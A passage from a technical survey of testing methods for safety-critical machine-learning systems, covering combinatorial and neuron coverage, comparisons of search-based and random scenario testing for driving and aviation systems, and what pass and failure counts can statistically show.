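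Engineers at Bosch used pair coverage to find gaps in sets of test images. Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, describe a scenario in which a child crosses the road in front of a car. It has ten parameters, including the time of day, fog, the state of the road and the contrast between the person and the background. Requiring wet or icy roads to have reflections leaves 9,216 full combinations. The free tool PICT covered all 321 possible pairs with 21 tests, and all triples with 73. Eight existing scenarios covered 175 of the pairs (55%), and PICT listed 15 more tests that would cover the rest.

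Random selection did fairly well in this small example. On average, 21 random tests missed about 28 pairs and 50 missed about three, while 100 usually covered them all or missed one or two. Systematic selection is most useful when some pairs are rare or when each test image takes a lot of work to make. It also scales well. For a model of roads and lanes with 1.8 trillion full combinations, only 420 tests were needed to cover all pairs. When Gladisch and colleagues added road friction as a parameter, they needed only 63 more tests because PICT could build on the existing 420.

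The same method can check existing images. Cityscapes is a public collection of street photographs in which each pixel has a label, such as "road" or "tunnel". Gladisch and colleagues treated the presence or absence of each of 34 labels as a parameter, which gives 2,244 pairs of values. The training images covered 89.8% of these and the validation images 82.9%. No validation image contained a tunnel, for example. Some other gaps were less useful to find, because every image showed part of the camera car and the tool suggested adding images without it. The experiments measured only coverage, so they don't show whether a network would fail on the suggested images.

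A coverage report doesn't show which conditions are missing from the list of parameters. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) tested a network that marks railway tracks in images. Their test set covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7%, but the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, so this figure didn't reflect the lack of fog. When they added artificial fog to all the test images, the average overlap between the predicted and true regions fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. Artificial fog may be harder or easier for the network than real fog.

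### Predicting larger combinations from pairs

Even triples of conditions can be too many to test, so a tester may want to predict their results from tests of single conditions and pairs. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) does this for changes to a network's input, such as blur, brightness and zoom. It scores each combination by the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly.

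With three kinds of change and six levels of each (zero means no change), there are 216 combinations. One has no change, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three. TestifAI runs the 91 combinations with at most two changes, then trains a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the results to predict the other 125. It uses a random forest because changes often interact. If they acted independently, multiplying the accuracies for each change would be enough. For example, a network that is right on 90% of images with one change, 80% with another and 70% with the third would be right on about 50% with all three.

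Arif and colleagues tried this on four image tasks and one text task. Over 90% of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the true score, though this figure is slightly inflated because it includes the 91 combinations used for training. A stricter test used the 27 combinations in which all three changes were at level 3 or higher, none of which TestifAI had run. It predicted their average score to within 11 points. Skipping the 125 combinations not used for training cut the number of network runs by 58%, and also stopping each test once its score had settled increased the reduction to as much as 83%. With four kinds of change, TestifAI would have to run 171 of the 1,296 combinations.

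The method predicts how larger combinations behave from how pairs behave. It would miss the aircraft detector's failure, which occurs only when three conditions coincide, because each condition alone and each pair would look normal. Arif and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest running a few three-way tests where testers suspect such effects. The predictions are also averages over many inputs, so they don't identify the inputs on which the network fails. A tester shouldn't count a predicted combination as covered, but the predictions can help in choosing which triples to run first.

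### Covering every bin: the VerticalCAS case

A stricter measure requires at least one test in every full combination of bins. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, applied it to VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid an intruder. Their aim was to turn the European aviation regulator's request for complete coverage of the ODD into something that engineers can calculate. They divided five variables into bins:

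| Variable | Range | Bins | Bins after collapsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the intruder | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine values | 9 | 1 |
| All combinations | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

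Reducing the last advisory and the intruder's vertical speed to one bin each removed 99.7% of the combinations. Two constraints then removed combinations that Stefani and colleagues considered impossible or harmless, leaving 76,416.

They compared these bins with 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations. The data covered 6,455 of the 192,000 bins, or 3.36%, with an average of about 300 rows in each. After the constraints, the data covered 2,001 of the 76,416 remaining bins, or 2.62%. The percentage fell because the constraints removed more than two thirds of the covered bins but only about 60% of all bins. The earlier simulations were not designed for coverage, so low coverage is unsurprising. The list of 74,415 empty bins is more useful, because engineers can turn it into new scenarios. A single encounter passes through many bins as the seconds count down, so filling them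 all would take far fewer than 74,415 runs.

Full coverage of the reduced set would mean much only if the four removals are justified. The intruder's vertical speed has one bin because the intruder flew level in all the scenarios. A single bin is reasonable if the claim is about level intruders, but the stated range includes intruders that climb or descend at up to 3,200 ft/min, and the other 31 bins remain untested.

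Removing the previous advisory is harder to justify. Stefani and colleagues argue that it keeps the advice consistent and doesn't describe the geometry of the encounter. But it is an input to the system, so the system may give different advice in the same geometry after "climb" than after "descend". With a single bin for the previous advisory, a test that begins with no advisory counts as covering all nine cases. Even if the data included all nine cases in every covered bin, they would cover only about 0.1% of the original 55 million combinations.

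The first constraint has a sound physical basis. It keeps only altitude differences that the aircraft could close in the time left:

*h*ₘₐₓ(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ),

where *h*ₘₐₓ is in feet and τ is the time to closest approach in seconds. The 100 feet is the limit for a near collision, and 53.3 feet per second is the maximum vertical speed. At ten seconds, the limit is 633 feet, and from about 26 seconds it includes the full range. If the intruder can also climb or descend, the closing speed doubles and the limit at ten seconds rises to 1,167 feet, so this constraint depends on the level intruder too. It also removes states in which the system could give a needless alarm, which matters if the requirements limit false alarms.

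The second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, such as when the pilot's own aircraft is below the intruder and descending. By a rough calculation, it has the larger effect, since the altitude limit removes about a fifth of the 192,000 bins and this rule removes half of the rest. Stefani and colleagues say that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination, but aircraft that are moving apart can start to converge. Suppose the pilot's aircraft is 200 feet below the intruder and descending, with 20 seconds to go. A climb averaging 600 ft/min from then on would bring it to the intruder's altitude just as they meet. The altitude constraint allows for such a change because it assumes that the aircraft can use its full vertical speed whatever it is doing now, whereas the second constraint assumes that the aircraft will carry on as before.

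This matters because the system's own advice can cause the change. If it tells a pilot to descend and then, a few seconds later, to climb back through the intruder's altitude, the error happens while the aircraft are moving apart and after a particular advisory. The second constraint and the single bin for advisories each hide this case. Many of the removed bins had been covered, perhaps because good advice makes the aircraft diverge. Keeping the diverging encounters would leave about 153,000 bins, or about 1.4 million if the nine advisories were also kept separate. Engineers could reduce the number by giving these states larger bins instead of leaving them out.

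### Neuron coverage

The coverage measures above require someone to list the conditions that matter. Neuron coverage seemed to avoid this by measuring how much of the network the tests exercise, much as code coverage does for an ordinary program. Code coverage is of little use for a network because the network usually runs the same lines of code for every image.

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage. The full test set of 10,000 handwritten digits activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three digit classifiers, which suggested that ordinary testing left much of a network unexercised. *DeepXplore* changed images so that they activated new neurons and made several networks disagree about the label. Soon after, *DeepTest* applied neuron coverage to driving. It added effects such as rain, fog and blur to road images, kept combinations that activated new neurons, and checked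 whether the steering angle changed when it shouldn't.

Other researchers then defined stricter coverage measures. One divides each neuron's normal range into sections and counts the sections reached, and another counts neurons whose output goes outside the range seen in training. *DeepHunter* (2018), another search guided by coverage, raised the second measure from 0.7% to 10.3% on one network and from 0.04% to 3.1% on another.

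Ben Braiek and Khomh (2019), in *DeepEvolution*, used metaheuristics for the same purpose. Each candidate is a list of settings for image changes, such as brightness, blur and rotation. Its fitness is

0.1 × (neurons that the original image did not activate) + 1.0 × (neurons that no earlier test activated).

They tried seven metaheuristics, each with a population of ten and ten generations. Starting from 50 images of digits, which alone covered 44.8% of the neurons, the searches gave these results:

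| Metaheuristic | Neuron coverage | Misread images found |
|---|---|---|
| Bat algorithm | 94.9% | 488 |
| Cuckoo search | 94.7% | 1,567 |
| Whale optimisation | 94.6% | 1,702 |
| Moth-flame optimisation | 93.1% | 1,343 |
| Grey wolf optimisation | 92.8% | 1,298 |
| Particle swarm | 91.1% | 1,116 |
| Multi-verse optimisation | 86.6% | 378 |

Six of the methods rank almost the same by coverage as by errors, but the bat algorithm had the highest coverage and found fewer than a third as many errors as cuckoo search. The six may rank alike because methods that explore widely do well on both measures. The experiment had no search that ignored coverage, so there is no way to tell how many errors the image changes would have caused without that guidance. DeepEvolution found more differences between a network and its compressed version than the rival tool TensorFuzz did, but TensorFuzz is also guided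 by coverage.

At about the same time, doubts grew about whether coverage is linked to faults. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports a weak negative correlation (−0.16 to −0.29) between neuron coverage and a score for how well a network resists small changes to its input. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compared 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. For one elaborate coverage measure, sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial examples (inputs altered on purpose to fool the network), with a correlation of −0.54. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) likewise found that coverage rarely correlated significantly with the number of faults.

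*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed an earlier result that searches guided by coverage find fewer defects than methods that use the network's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output. But retraining with a gradient method did not repair the defects that the coverage searches had found, so the two approaches probably expose different weaknesses.

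Newer measures have brought new problems. NLC, from 2023, drops the thresholds and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary, individually and together. Kim and colleagues show that adding tests can lower NLC. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, and two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. NLC's designers ignore tests that lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the value varied by up to 10.4%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

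Researchers have continued to propose coverage measures, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several on language models. With the same texts, the neuron coverage of Llama-2 fell from 97% at a threshold of 0.25 to 60% at 0.5 and 37% at 0.75.

The researchers then added two kinds of altered text to the original tests, one that made the model give a wrong answer and one that contained harmless noise. The error-causing texts raised coverage by only 0.32% more than the noise did. For example, in one group of models, the share of neurons outside their normal range rose by 22.1 percentage points with the error-causing texts and 21.6 with the noise. The measures mostly rose with any new text, whether or not it caused errors. Using neuron coverage to guide test generation produced less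 than 5% more texts that fooled the model.

Coverage did better as a measure of variety. In 26 of 33 set-ups, it ranked a varied set of texts above sets made from near copies of a few texts. Kim and colleagues object to this kind of test because a network can process near copies differently even when they look alike to people. But a tester who wants varied inputs usually cares about real-world differences, which the other measures capture directly.

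### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Adding tests to a suite can't undo a failure already found, and it can't lower coverage if the measure counts a fixed set of items. Coverage and the number of faults found therefore tend to rise together as a suite grows, even if higher coverage doesn't itself help find faults. A fair comparison needs suites of equal size, as in the 2020 study of 200 test sets.

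In *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*, Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) made 50 faulty versions of a simulated cruise control and counted how many each test suite exposed. Suites that covered all pairs of values found more faults than suites that covered only single values. However, one pairwise suite had 80 scenarios and its single-value counterpart had seven, so the difference may be partly due to suite size. The results also may not apply to learned components, because the cruise control was ordinary software and a tool inserted its faults at random.

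Another of their comparisons used two suites of 80 scenarios, both covering all pairs of bins. One suite used a fixed value for each bin, chosen by experts, and the other drew a random value from the bin each time. The random values exposed significantly more faults. A suite of 30 scenarios, which covered pairs of the discrete values and drew the continuous ones from their full ranges, did about as well as the 80 with fixed values. The choice of values within bins can therefore matter as much as the number of bins covered.

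Birkemeyer and colleagues also added a simple form of feedback. If nothing came into the car's sensor range in the first ten seconds, they drew new values, up to 50 times. Redrawing clearly helped one of the small suites that covered single values but made little difference to the pairwise suites. Redrawing is much weaker than a search with a failure score, so these results don't show how much such a search could gain inside each bin.

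There is less evidence about combinations of conditions for learned components than for ordinary software. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) used combinatorial coverage to select sets of handwritten digits that were hard for a classifier. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) warns that the usefulness of such measures depends heavily on the dataset. Many faults in ordinary software come from one condition or a pair, which is the usual argument for pairwise testing, but nobody has shown this for learned components in general.

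The link can be weak even for a well-chosen set of bins. In the VerticalCAS case, a single data point covers a bin that is 30 feet high, 200 ft/min wide and one second long. If the system fails in 5% of a bin, it would take 14 random tests there to have an even chance of finding the failure. A run that enters the right bin and triggers the fault can still pass the test oracle, because the wrong advice happened to do no harm that time.

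Another gap in the studies of neuron coverage is that most use adversarial examples as their faults, which limits the case both for and against the measure. Kim and colleagues point out that developers also make mistakes in the code or the training settings, and that no comprehensive benchmark of real faults in neural networks exists yet. As a partial substitute, they made 101 deliberately faulty versions of image classifiers. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them. The same images with small adversarial changes, too weak to alter the original network's answers, exposed 46. A tester who looked only for wrong answers from the original network would have discarded those altered images.

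## Comparing search with random and combinatorial testing

A search that finds hundreds of failures may still be wasted effort if random scenarios would have exposed the same weaknesses. Several research groups have therefore compared search with simpler methods on the same system. Their results disagree, in one case even for the same search method on the same driving system.

### What a fair comparison needs

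Both methods should get the same test budget. Counting simulator runs is the simplest way to measure it, but this ignores time spent outside the simulator, for example on fitting a surrogate or tuning settings. Both methods should also use the same search space and test oracle, and store their results in the same way. In the key-point comparison described earlier, a difference in how the methods stored results probably exaggerated MOSA's lead over random search.

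Search and random testing both depend on chance, so each needs repeated runs, commonly 10 or 20. A significance test shows whether chance alone could easily explain a difference, but with enough repeats even a trivial difference becomes significant. Researchers therefore also report an effect size. A common choice is Vargha and Delaney's Â₁₂, the probability that a randomly chosen run of one method beats a randomly chosen run of the other, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means neither method wins more often, and 0.75 means the first method wins three times out of four if there are no ties.

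The measure also has to match the purpose. A developer who needs one failure to debug cares about the time to the first failure, but a tester who wants to find out how far a weakness extends needs failures from all over the failure region.

### When random testing is enough

If failures fill a share *p* of the search space, the chance that *n* random runs include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to four values of *p*. The first two are the shares of failing scenarios in the valet-parking grid, under the large and small definitions of failure, and the other two are hypothetical.

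| Share of scenarios that fail | Chance of a failure in 2,000 runs | Runs for a 95% chance | Time at ten seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | almost 100% | about 80 | 14 minutes |
| 0.4% | almost 100% | about 750 | 2 hours |
| 0.01% | 18% | about 30,000 | 3.5 days |
| 0.001% | 2% | about 300,000 | 5 weeks |

The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so random testing does as well with thirty parameters as with three if failures fill the same share of the space. But failures that depend on more parameters usually fill a smaller share. A failure that needs each of four parameters to be in a particular tenth of its range fills one ten-thousandth of the space.

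### Random testing against Pareto search

Sorokin and colleagues argue that a search guided by a Pareto front is unsuited to covering a failure region. With two scores, the front is a curve, because improving one score of a run on it means worsening the other. The failing runs fill the whole area beyond both thresholds, which a curve can't cover. In general, a front for *m* scores has at most *m* − 1 dimensions, while the failing runs fill an *m*-dimensional region. Similarly, in the space of the three valet-parking parameters, the failing scenarios form a solid region, and those on the front form at most a surface inside it.

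To test this, they needed to measure how well a set of failures covers the failure region. Their measure, the Coverage Inverted Distance (CID), is the average distance from each known failure to the nearest failure that the method found:

CID = (1/|*Z*|) Σ min ‖*z* − *x*‖.

The sum is over the known failures *z* in the set *Z*, and the minimum is over the failures *x* that the method found. The known failures come from the grid of 15,625 valet-parking runs described earlier. Lower values are better.

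In an invented example with one parameter, the time at which the pedestrian sets off, the known failures occur at 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 4.0 seconds. A search finds five failures, at 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 seconds. The distances from each known failure to the nearest one found are 0, 0, 0 and 2.6, so the search's CID, which is their average, is 0.65. Random testing finds only two failures, at 1.2 and 3.9 seconds, but its distances are 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.1, which give a much better CID of 0.125.

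Sorokin and colleagues compared random testing with three searches: NSGA-II, the particle swarm OMOPSO, and a version of NSGA-II with two additions from DeepJanus, its reward for distance from earlier tests and its replacement of the worst scenarios. Every method got 2,000 valet-parking runs, repeated ten times. The table shows the average CID:

| Failure region (share of grid) | Random | NSGA-II | NSGA-II with added variety | Swarm |
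|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (3.6%) | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 |
| Medium (0.6%) | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
| Small (0.4%) | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 |

Random testing had the best average in every row. Its lead over NSGA-II was significant for the large and medium regions but not for the small one, and its lead over the more varied NSGA-II was significant only for the large region. The result was clearer for the digit classifier. Starting from 20 images of the digit 5, with 1,000 tests per search, random testing beat NSGA-II and the swarm in about 98% of comparisons and the more varied NSGA-II in over 90%. The searches' settings were tuned in preliminary experiments, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain these results.

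The argument about dimensions doesn't explain these results, though. It applies to the final front of a perfectly converged search, whereas the experiment's count included every failure from every generation, even scenarios far from the front. Any finite list of tests also has zero dimensions, whether a search or a random generator produced it, so the spread of the tests is what matters.

A more likely cause is that NSGA-II keeps generating new scenarios from its best ones. In one run on the large region, it found 429 failures and random testing found 89, but NSGA-II's failures lay close together, while those from random testing were spread over the region. On average, the additions from DeepJanus closed about half of the gap in CID.

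NSGA-II found a first failure in fewer iterations than random testing. For the small region, it needed 3.4 on average and random testing needed 10. For the large region, the averages were 1.5 and 5, but the figure for random testing looks too high. If an iteration is 40 runs, as in NSGA-II, the 3.6% failure rate means random testing should usually find a failure in its first iteration. NSGA-II's first generation is also a random sample, so the two methods should perform about equally well that early.

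The study is good evidence that a Pareto search can cover a failure region badly, even when it finds several times as many failures as random testing. However, both systems failed often enough to suit random testing. Between 18% and 27% of the digits in the reference set failed, depending on the oracle, and even the small valet-parking region filled 0.4% of the grid. As the region shrank, the ratio of NSGA-II's CID to that of random testing fell from about 3 to 1.6. If failures were as rare as one in 10,000, random testing would usually find none.

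### A setting that held back the baseline

In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment in which the learning method MORLOT had seemed to clearly beat random testing on the driving system TransFuser. They traced MORLOT's advantage to one setting in the published code.

The setting controls how the test program detects a collision. The program can use the simulator's collision sensor, or it can compute the distance between the two objects and check whether it has reached zero. In many collisions, the sensor registered contact while the computed distance was still slightly above zero. MORLOT's code set the distance to zero whenever the sensor registered a collision, so these collisions counted for MORLOT. With the default setting, the random baseline used only the computed distance and missed most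 of its collisions.

Giamattei and colleagues ran each method 20 times for four hours on each of three roads. These are the average numbers of violations per search:

| Road | MORLOT | Random, default setting | Random, corrected setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 1.70 | 6.20 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 5.50 | 15.35 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 1.10 | 5.30 |

With the correction, random testing and MORLOT violated about the same number of requirements, with no significant difference on any road. Random testing also made the car hit other vehicles, which only MORLOT had done in the original results. On the left turn, random testing caused 9.2 such collisions per search and MORLOT caused 9.6. The replication did not include MOSA or FITEST, so it doesn't show how they compare with MORLOT under the corrected setting.

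MORLOT had two weaknesses that kept it from learning. Its table had a row for each exact combination of 19 measurements, such as speeds and positions. The same combination almost never recurred, so the table kept growing and past experience was of little use. MORLOT also concentrated on whichever unviolated requirement gave the highest reward. Once it had found the easy violations, this was often the rule against hitting fixed objects such as traffic signs, a rule that no method violated in any search.

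Giamattei and colleagues then replaced the table with a neural network, which can treat similar situations alike, and trained it only to cause a collision between the tested car and the vehicle in front. It caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight road and the right turn, but fewer on the left turn. Its reward rose as the two vehicles got closer, and it learned to steer the front vehicle back towards the tested car without causing a crash.

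### Search against combinatorial suites

Search beats random testing most clearly on the measures it was designed to improve. *A search-based framework for automatic generation of testing environments for cyber–physical systems* (Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol, 2022) tested a thermostat, a mobile robot and a lane-keeping car. With equal numbers of evaluations, a single-score genetic algorithm and NSGA-II both produced scenarios with much better scores than random search did. The scores came from simplified models of the systems, so this comparison mainly shows that the search could optimise those scores. Similarly, *TESTNAV* beat random search at recovering a Pareto front, but recovering the front was the goal of its search.

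In *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) used a measure that no method optimised directly. They tested two emergency-braking systems in scenarios with up to three vehicles and two pedestrians, and distinguished five kinds of crash: hitting the vehicle ahead, and a front or side collision with either of the two pedestrians. They classified a pedestrian collision as front or side by which side of a box drawn around the pedestrian the car struck. All the methods used the same parameters and the same rules against impossible combinations.

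The search used a genetic algorithm that favoured a short time to collision. It produced ten test sets for each system, each combining six short searches, with roughly 900 to 1,020 tests in total. Random testing also produced ten sets. One combinatorial suite covered all pairs of values, and another covered all triples.

| Method | Tests | Failures, first system | Kinds of crash, first system | Failures, second system | Kinds of crash, second system |
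|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search (average) | about 970 | 198 | 3.3 | 397 | 3.4 |
| Random (average) | 978 | 39 | 2.8 | 34 | 3.1 |
| All pairs | 978 | 36 | 4 | 77 | 5 |
| All triples | 21,418 | 1,851 | 5 | 1,898 | 5 |

The search found five times as many failures as random testing on the first system and almost twelve times as many on the second, but hardly more kinds of crash. The pairwise suite found more kinds than the search did, with about the same number of tests. Most of the failures the search found on the first system involved the pedestrian who crossed from the right, sometimes from behind parked vehicles. These crashes were easy to produce, so the search kept generating them.

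On the second system, neither search nor random testing produced a front collision with the other pedestrian in about 19,000 tests combined. The pairwise suite produced this crash once, and the three-way suite produced it in 1.3% of its tests. Random testing would almost certainly have found a crash that common, so the three-way suite must have tried the relevant conditions much more often. A combinatorial suite must include every permitted pair or triple, even those that random sampling rarely draws.

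The experiment doesn't show that search in general is poor at finding different kinds of crash. Each search had only five generations after its first population of 40, and its score didn't reward finding a new kind. MOSA with a separate objective for each kind might have done better. The experiment also used only one pairwise suite, and another arrangement of the same pairs might miss the crash that this one found once.

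### Results from tool competitions

Tool competitions give independent teams the same task and time limit. In Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues (2023), *SBFT Tool Competition 2023*, six tools had three hours per run to design roads on which a simulated car would leave its lane. The organisers ranked the tools by the variety of failures they found. CRAG, which chooses road lengths and bends from a combinatorial model, came first with both drivers under test.

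In the next year's results, reported in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024), the ranking of the tools again depended on the measure. With a rule-based driver, the search tool OptAngle found an average of 167 failures per run, compared with 49 for the evolutionary tool AmbieGenVAE and 41 for CRAG, but OptAngle's failures were the least varied.

The second driver, a neural network that steers from camera images, failed less often. CRAG found about 17 failures per run with it, while AmbieGenVAE and OptAngle each found three or fewer. The organisers sorted all the failures into groups. CRAG's failures covered 96% of these groups, compared with 35% for AmbieGenVAE and 13% for OptAngle.

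By then CRAG used combinatorial testing to choose the general shape of a road and search to find a precise version that made the car fail. Its lead suggests that the two approaches work well together, but CRAG also described roads differently from its rivals, which may account for part of that lead. Neither competition included a purely random generator, so the results don't show how much any tool gained over random testing.

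*Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) describes a more recent and simpler entry in a drone competition. The tool places obstacles pseudo-randomly and uses a rough flight simulation to predict how close the drone will come to them. The rough simulation is about ten times faster than the full one.

Several recent competitions in self-driving car testing have focused on choosing which existing tests to run. The *2026 ICST Self driving Car Testing Tool Competition Report* (2026) compares four tools that prioritize tests, with a random strategy among the baselines. *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) reports on another such track.

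### What practitioners use

Practitioners at the carmaker studied by Song and colleagues said they already used techniques similar to subset simulation, which lies between random testing and search. It starts with random scenarios drawn from realistic traffic, keeps the most dangerous tenth, say, samples new scenarios around them, and repeats the process. With 1,000 runs at each stage, four stages would reach failures with a probability of one in 10,000 after about 4,000 runs, while random testing would need 100,000 runs to expect ten such failures. Subset simulation also estimates how probable a failure is, although the estimate depends on how well the traffic model matches real traffic. The practitioners saw large numbers of parameters as the method's main difficulty.

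They also rated highly a method that calculates its hardest cases instead of searching for them. It uses braking distances and acceleration limits to find the most difficult situation that a car should still be able to handle, such as merging into a barely sufficient gap. They found MORLOT's scenarios hard to interpret and possibly unrealistic. These are one company's opinions of published papers, and the practitioners did not run the methods against one another. They asked for a common framework for such comparisons.

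### Which method to try first

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from differences in how rare the failures were. Random testing did well on valet parking and handwritten digits, where failures were fairly common. In the emergency-braking study, the first system hit the vehicle ahead in one of 9,780 random tests and in five of about 10,000 search tests. Search can help more when failures are this rare, though these counts are too small to prove it.

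The number of parameters also matters, but it doesn't always favour search. With ten parameters, there are too many combinations for either method to cover a large failure region closely. The CID results come from systems with few enough parameters to build a reference grid. A search can still follow its scores towards a failure if small changes to a scenario have fairly predictable effects.

A sensible first step is to calculate any boundary cases that follow from the physics and then run a few hundred random scenarios. If 300 random scenarios all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the scenarios in the search space fail. If a search follows, these runs can serve as its first population or as training data for a surrogate.

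If several of the random scenarios fail, more random runs are a good way to map the failure region. If none fails but some come clearly closer to failure than others, the scores can guide a search. If the scores are nearly all the same, the fitness function probably needs to be improved before a search can help.

When the parameters are mostly categories, such as vehicle type or approach direction, a pairwise suite is a better starting point than random draws. A search can then vary the speeds and timings within the combinations that came closest to failure, much as CRAG does with roads.

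This advice changes when the simulator is very slow, since 300 runs at five minutes each take 25 hours. With a budget of a few dozen runs, a surrogate-assisted search such as SAMOTA is worth trying from the start, because it beat random search within two hours on a driving system. A tester who plans to use the same search repeatedly should still run random testing at least once with the same budget and collision detection.

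## What a completed test campaign can and cannot show

At the end of a test campaign, the tester has some confirmed failures, a much longer list of passes and perhaps a coverage figure. Someone then has to decide whether the system may go into service. The same number of passes can justify very different conclusions, depending on how the tester chose the scenarios.

### What a failure disproves

One confirmed failure is enough to show that a system does not meet a requirement that should hold in every scenario within the ODD. If the valet-parking car must always keep its distance from people while it moves fast, a single run in which it comes too close at speed shows that it does not meet that requirement, whether a search or a random number generator proposed the scenario. The tester only has to be sure that the scenario lies within the ODD, that the oracle judged the run correctly and that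 the simulator did not cause the failure.

Many requirements for learned components allow some errors. If a detector must find at least 99% of pedestrians, one missed pedestrian doesn't show that it fails the requirement. Even 400 misses found by a search don't show that, because the search looked for misses without measuring how often they occur. A random sample can provide that evidence. In 2,000 random encounters, a detector that just meets the requirement misses about 20 pedestrians and very rarely misses 35, so 35 misses would be strong evidence that a detector fails it.

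### When a search finds nothing

If a search ends without a failure, the tester knows that this search, with this fitness function and budget, found none. Hauer and Holzmüller claim that a well-derived fitness function gives a basis for arguing completeness. If they are right, such a result would be much more valuable.

Hauer and Holzmüller combine two established techniques from software testing. Equivalence class testing groups inputs that a program should treat alike, and boundary value analysis tests the extremes of each group. In their method, each logical scenario is a group, and the concrete scenario with the lowest safety margin is its extreme.

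If the search has found the lowest margin and it is positive, every scenario in the group is safe, but it is hard to know whether the search has found it. An ordinary program that behaves differently above 30 km/h contains that comparison in its code, so a tester knows to try 30 and 31. A neural network has no such line of code from which a tester could find its worst case. Hauer and Holzmüller describe a search that stops when it finds no harder scenarios, reaches a maximum number of iterations or runs out of computing time, and none of these conditions proves that it has found the lowest margin.

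Suppose the margin falls smoothly to 0.8 metres under one set of conditions, but drops to −1 metre in a pocket that takes up 1% of the range of each of three parameters, or a millionth of the search space. A search that follows the scores will settle near 0.8 metres, and ten more searches will probably do the same. Their agreement shows only that the slope towards 0.8 metres is easy to follow. A fitness function that creates a slope towards the pocket would help, but the tester could design one only if they suspected that the pocket existed.

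There is also evidence against using one scenario to represent many. Birkemeyer and Schaefer, in *Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, conclude from the cruise-control experiment described earlier that expert-defined equivalence classes are insufficient. Hauer and Holzmüller choose their scenario by search, which should work better than an expert's fixed value, but their groups are also much broader than the expert-defined classes.

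The claim therefore fails as an argument for completeness, although a search that finds no failures can still be good evidence. One way to measure the strength of that evidence is for developers to plant known faults, for example 20, in copies of the system, and for the tester to run the same search on each copy with the same budget. If the search exposes 19 of them, finding no failures in the real system is strong evidence against faults of that kind, but it is weak evidence if the search exposes only six. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, which is harder to achieve for a network than for ordinary code because a developer can't create a gap in the training data by typing in a wrong line.

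Hauer and Holzmüller's method is better suited to comparing versions of a system. The hardest scenario for one version may be easy for the next, so they recommend searching again with the same logical scenarios and scores instead of rerunning a fixed list of concrete scenarios. If repeated searches found a lowest margin of 3 metres for the old version and 1 metre for the new one, the developers have a reason to find out what got worse.

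### Why the share of failures is not a failure rate

In the valet-parking comparison described earlier, the same car failed 21% of the scenarios in one NSGA-II search, 4.5% of the random scenarios and 3.6% of those in the grid. A different population size or mutation rate would have changed the 21%. A search can also give a failure rate that is too low if it gets stuck among scenarios the car handles safely.

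Even the 3.6% is not the rate at which the car would fail in a real car park, because the grid weights every combination of speeds and starting times equally. Suppose the car fails only when the pedestrian sets off between one and two seconds into the run. That window is a fifth of the permitted range, but perhaps only one real pedestrian in 500 sets off within it. If the other parameters are distributed as in the grid, the real failure rate is 0.036%, a hundred times lower.

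To estimate a rate directly, the tester has to draw scenarios independently from the conditions in which the system will operate. If the system fails in a share *p* of encounters, *n* independent draws all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

After 2,000 runs without a failure, the 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.15%. This means that if the true rate were higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in that many runs.

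This is less reassuring the more often the encounter happens. If 10,000 cars each meet one crossing pedestrian a day, a failure rate of 0.15% would mean 15 failures a day. Bounding the rate at one in a million would take three million clean runs, or nearly a year on one simulator at ten seconds per run.

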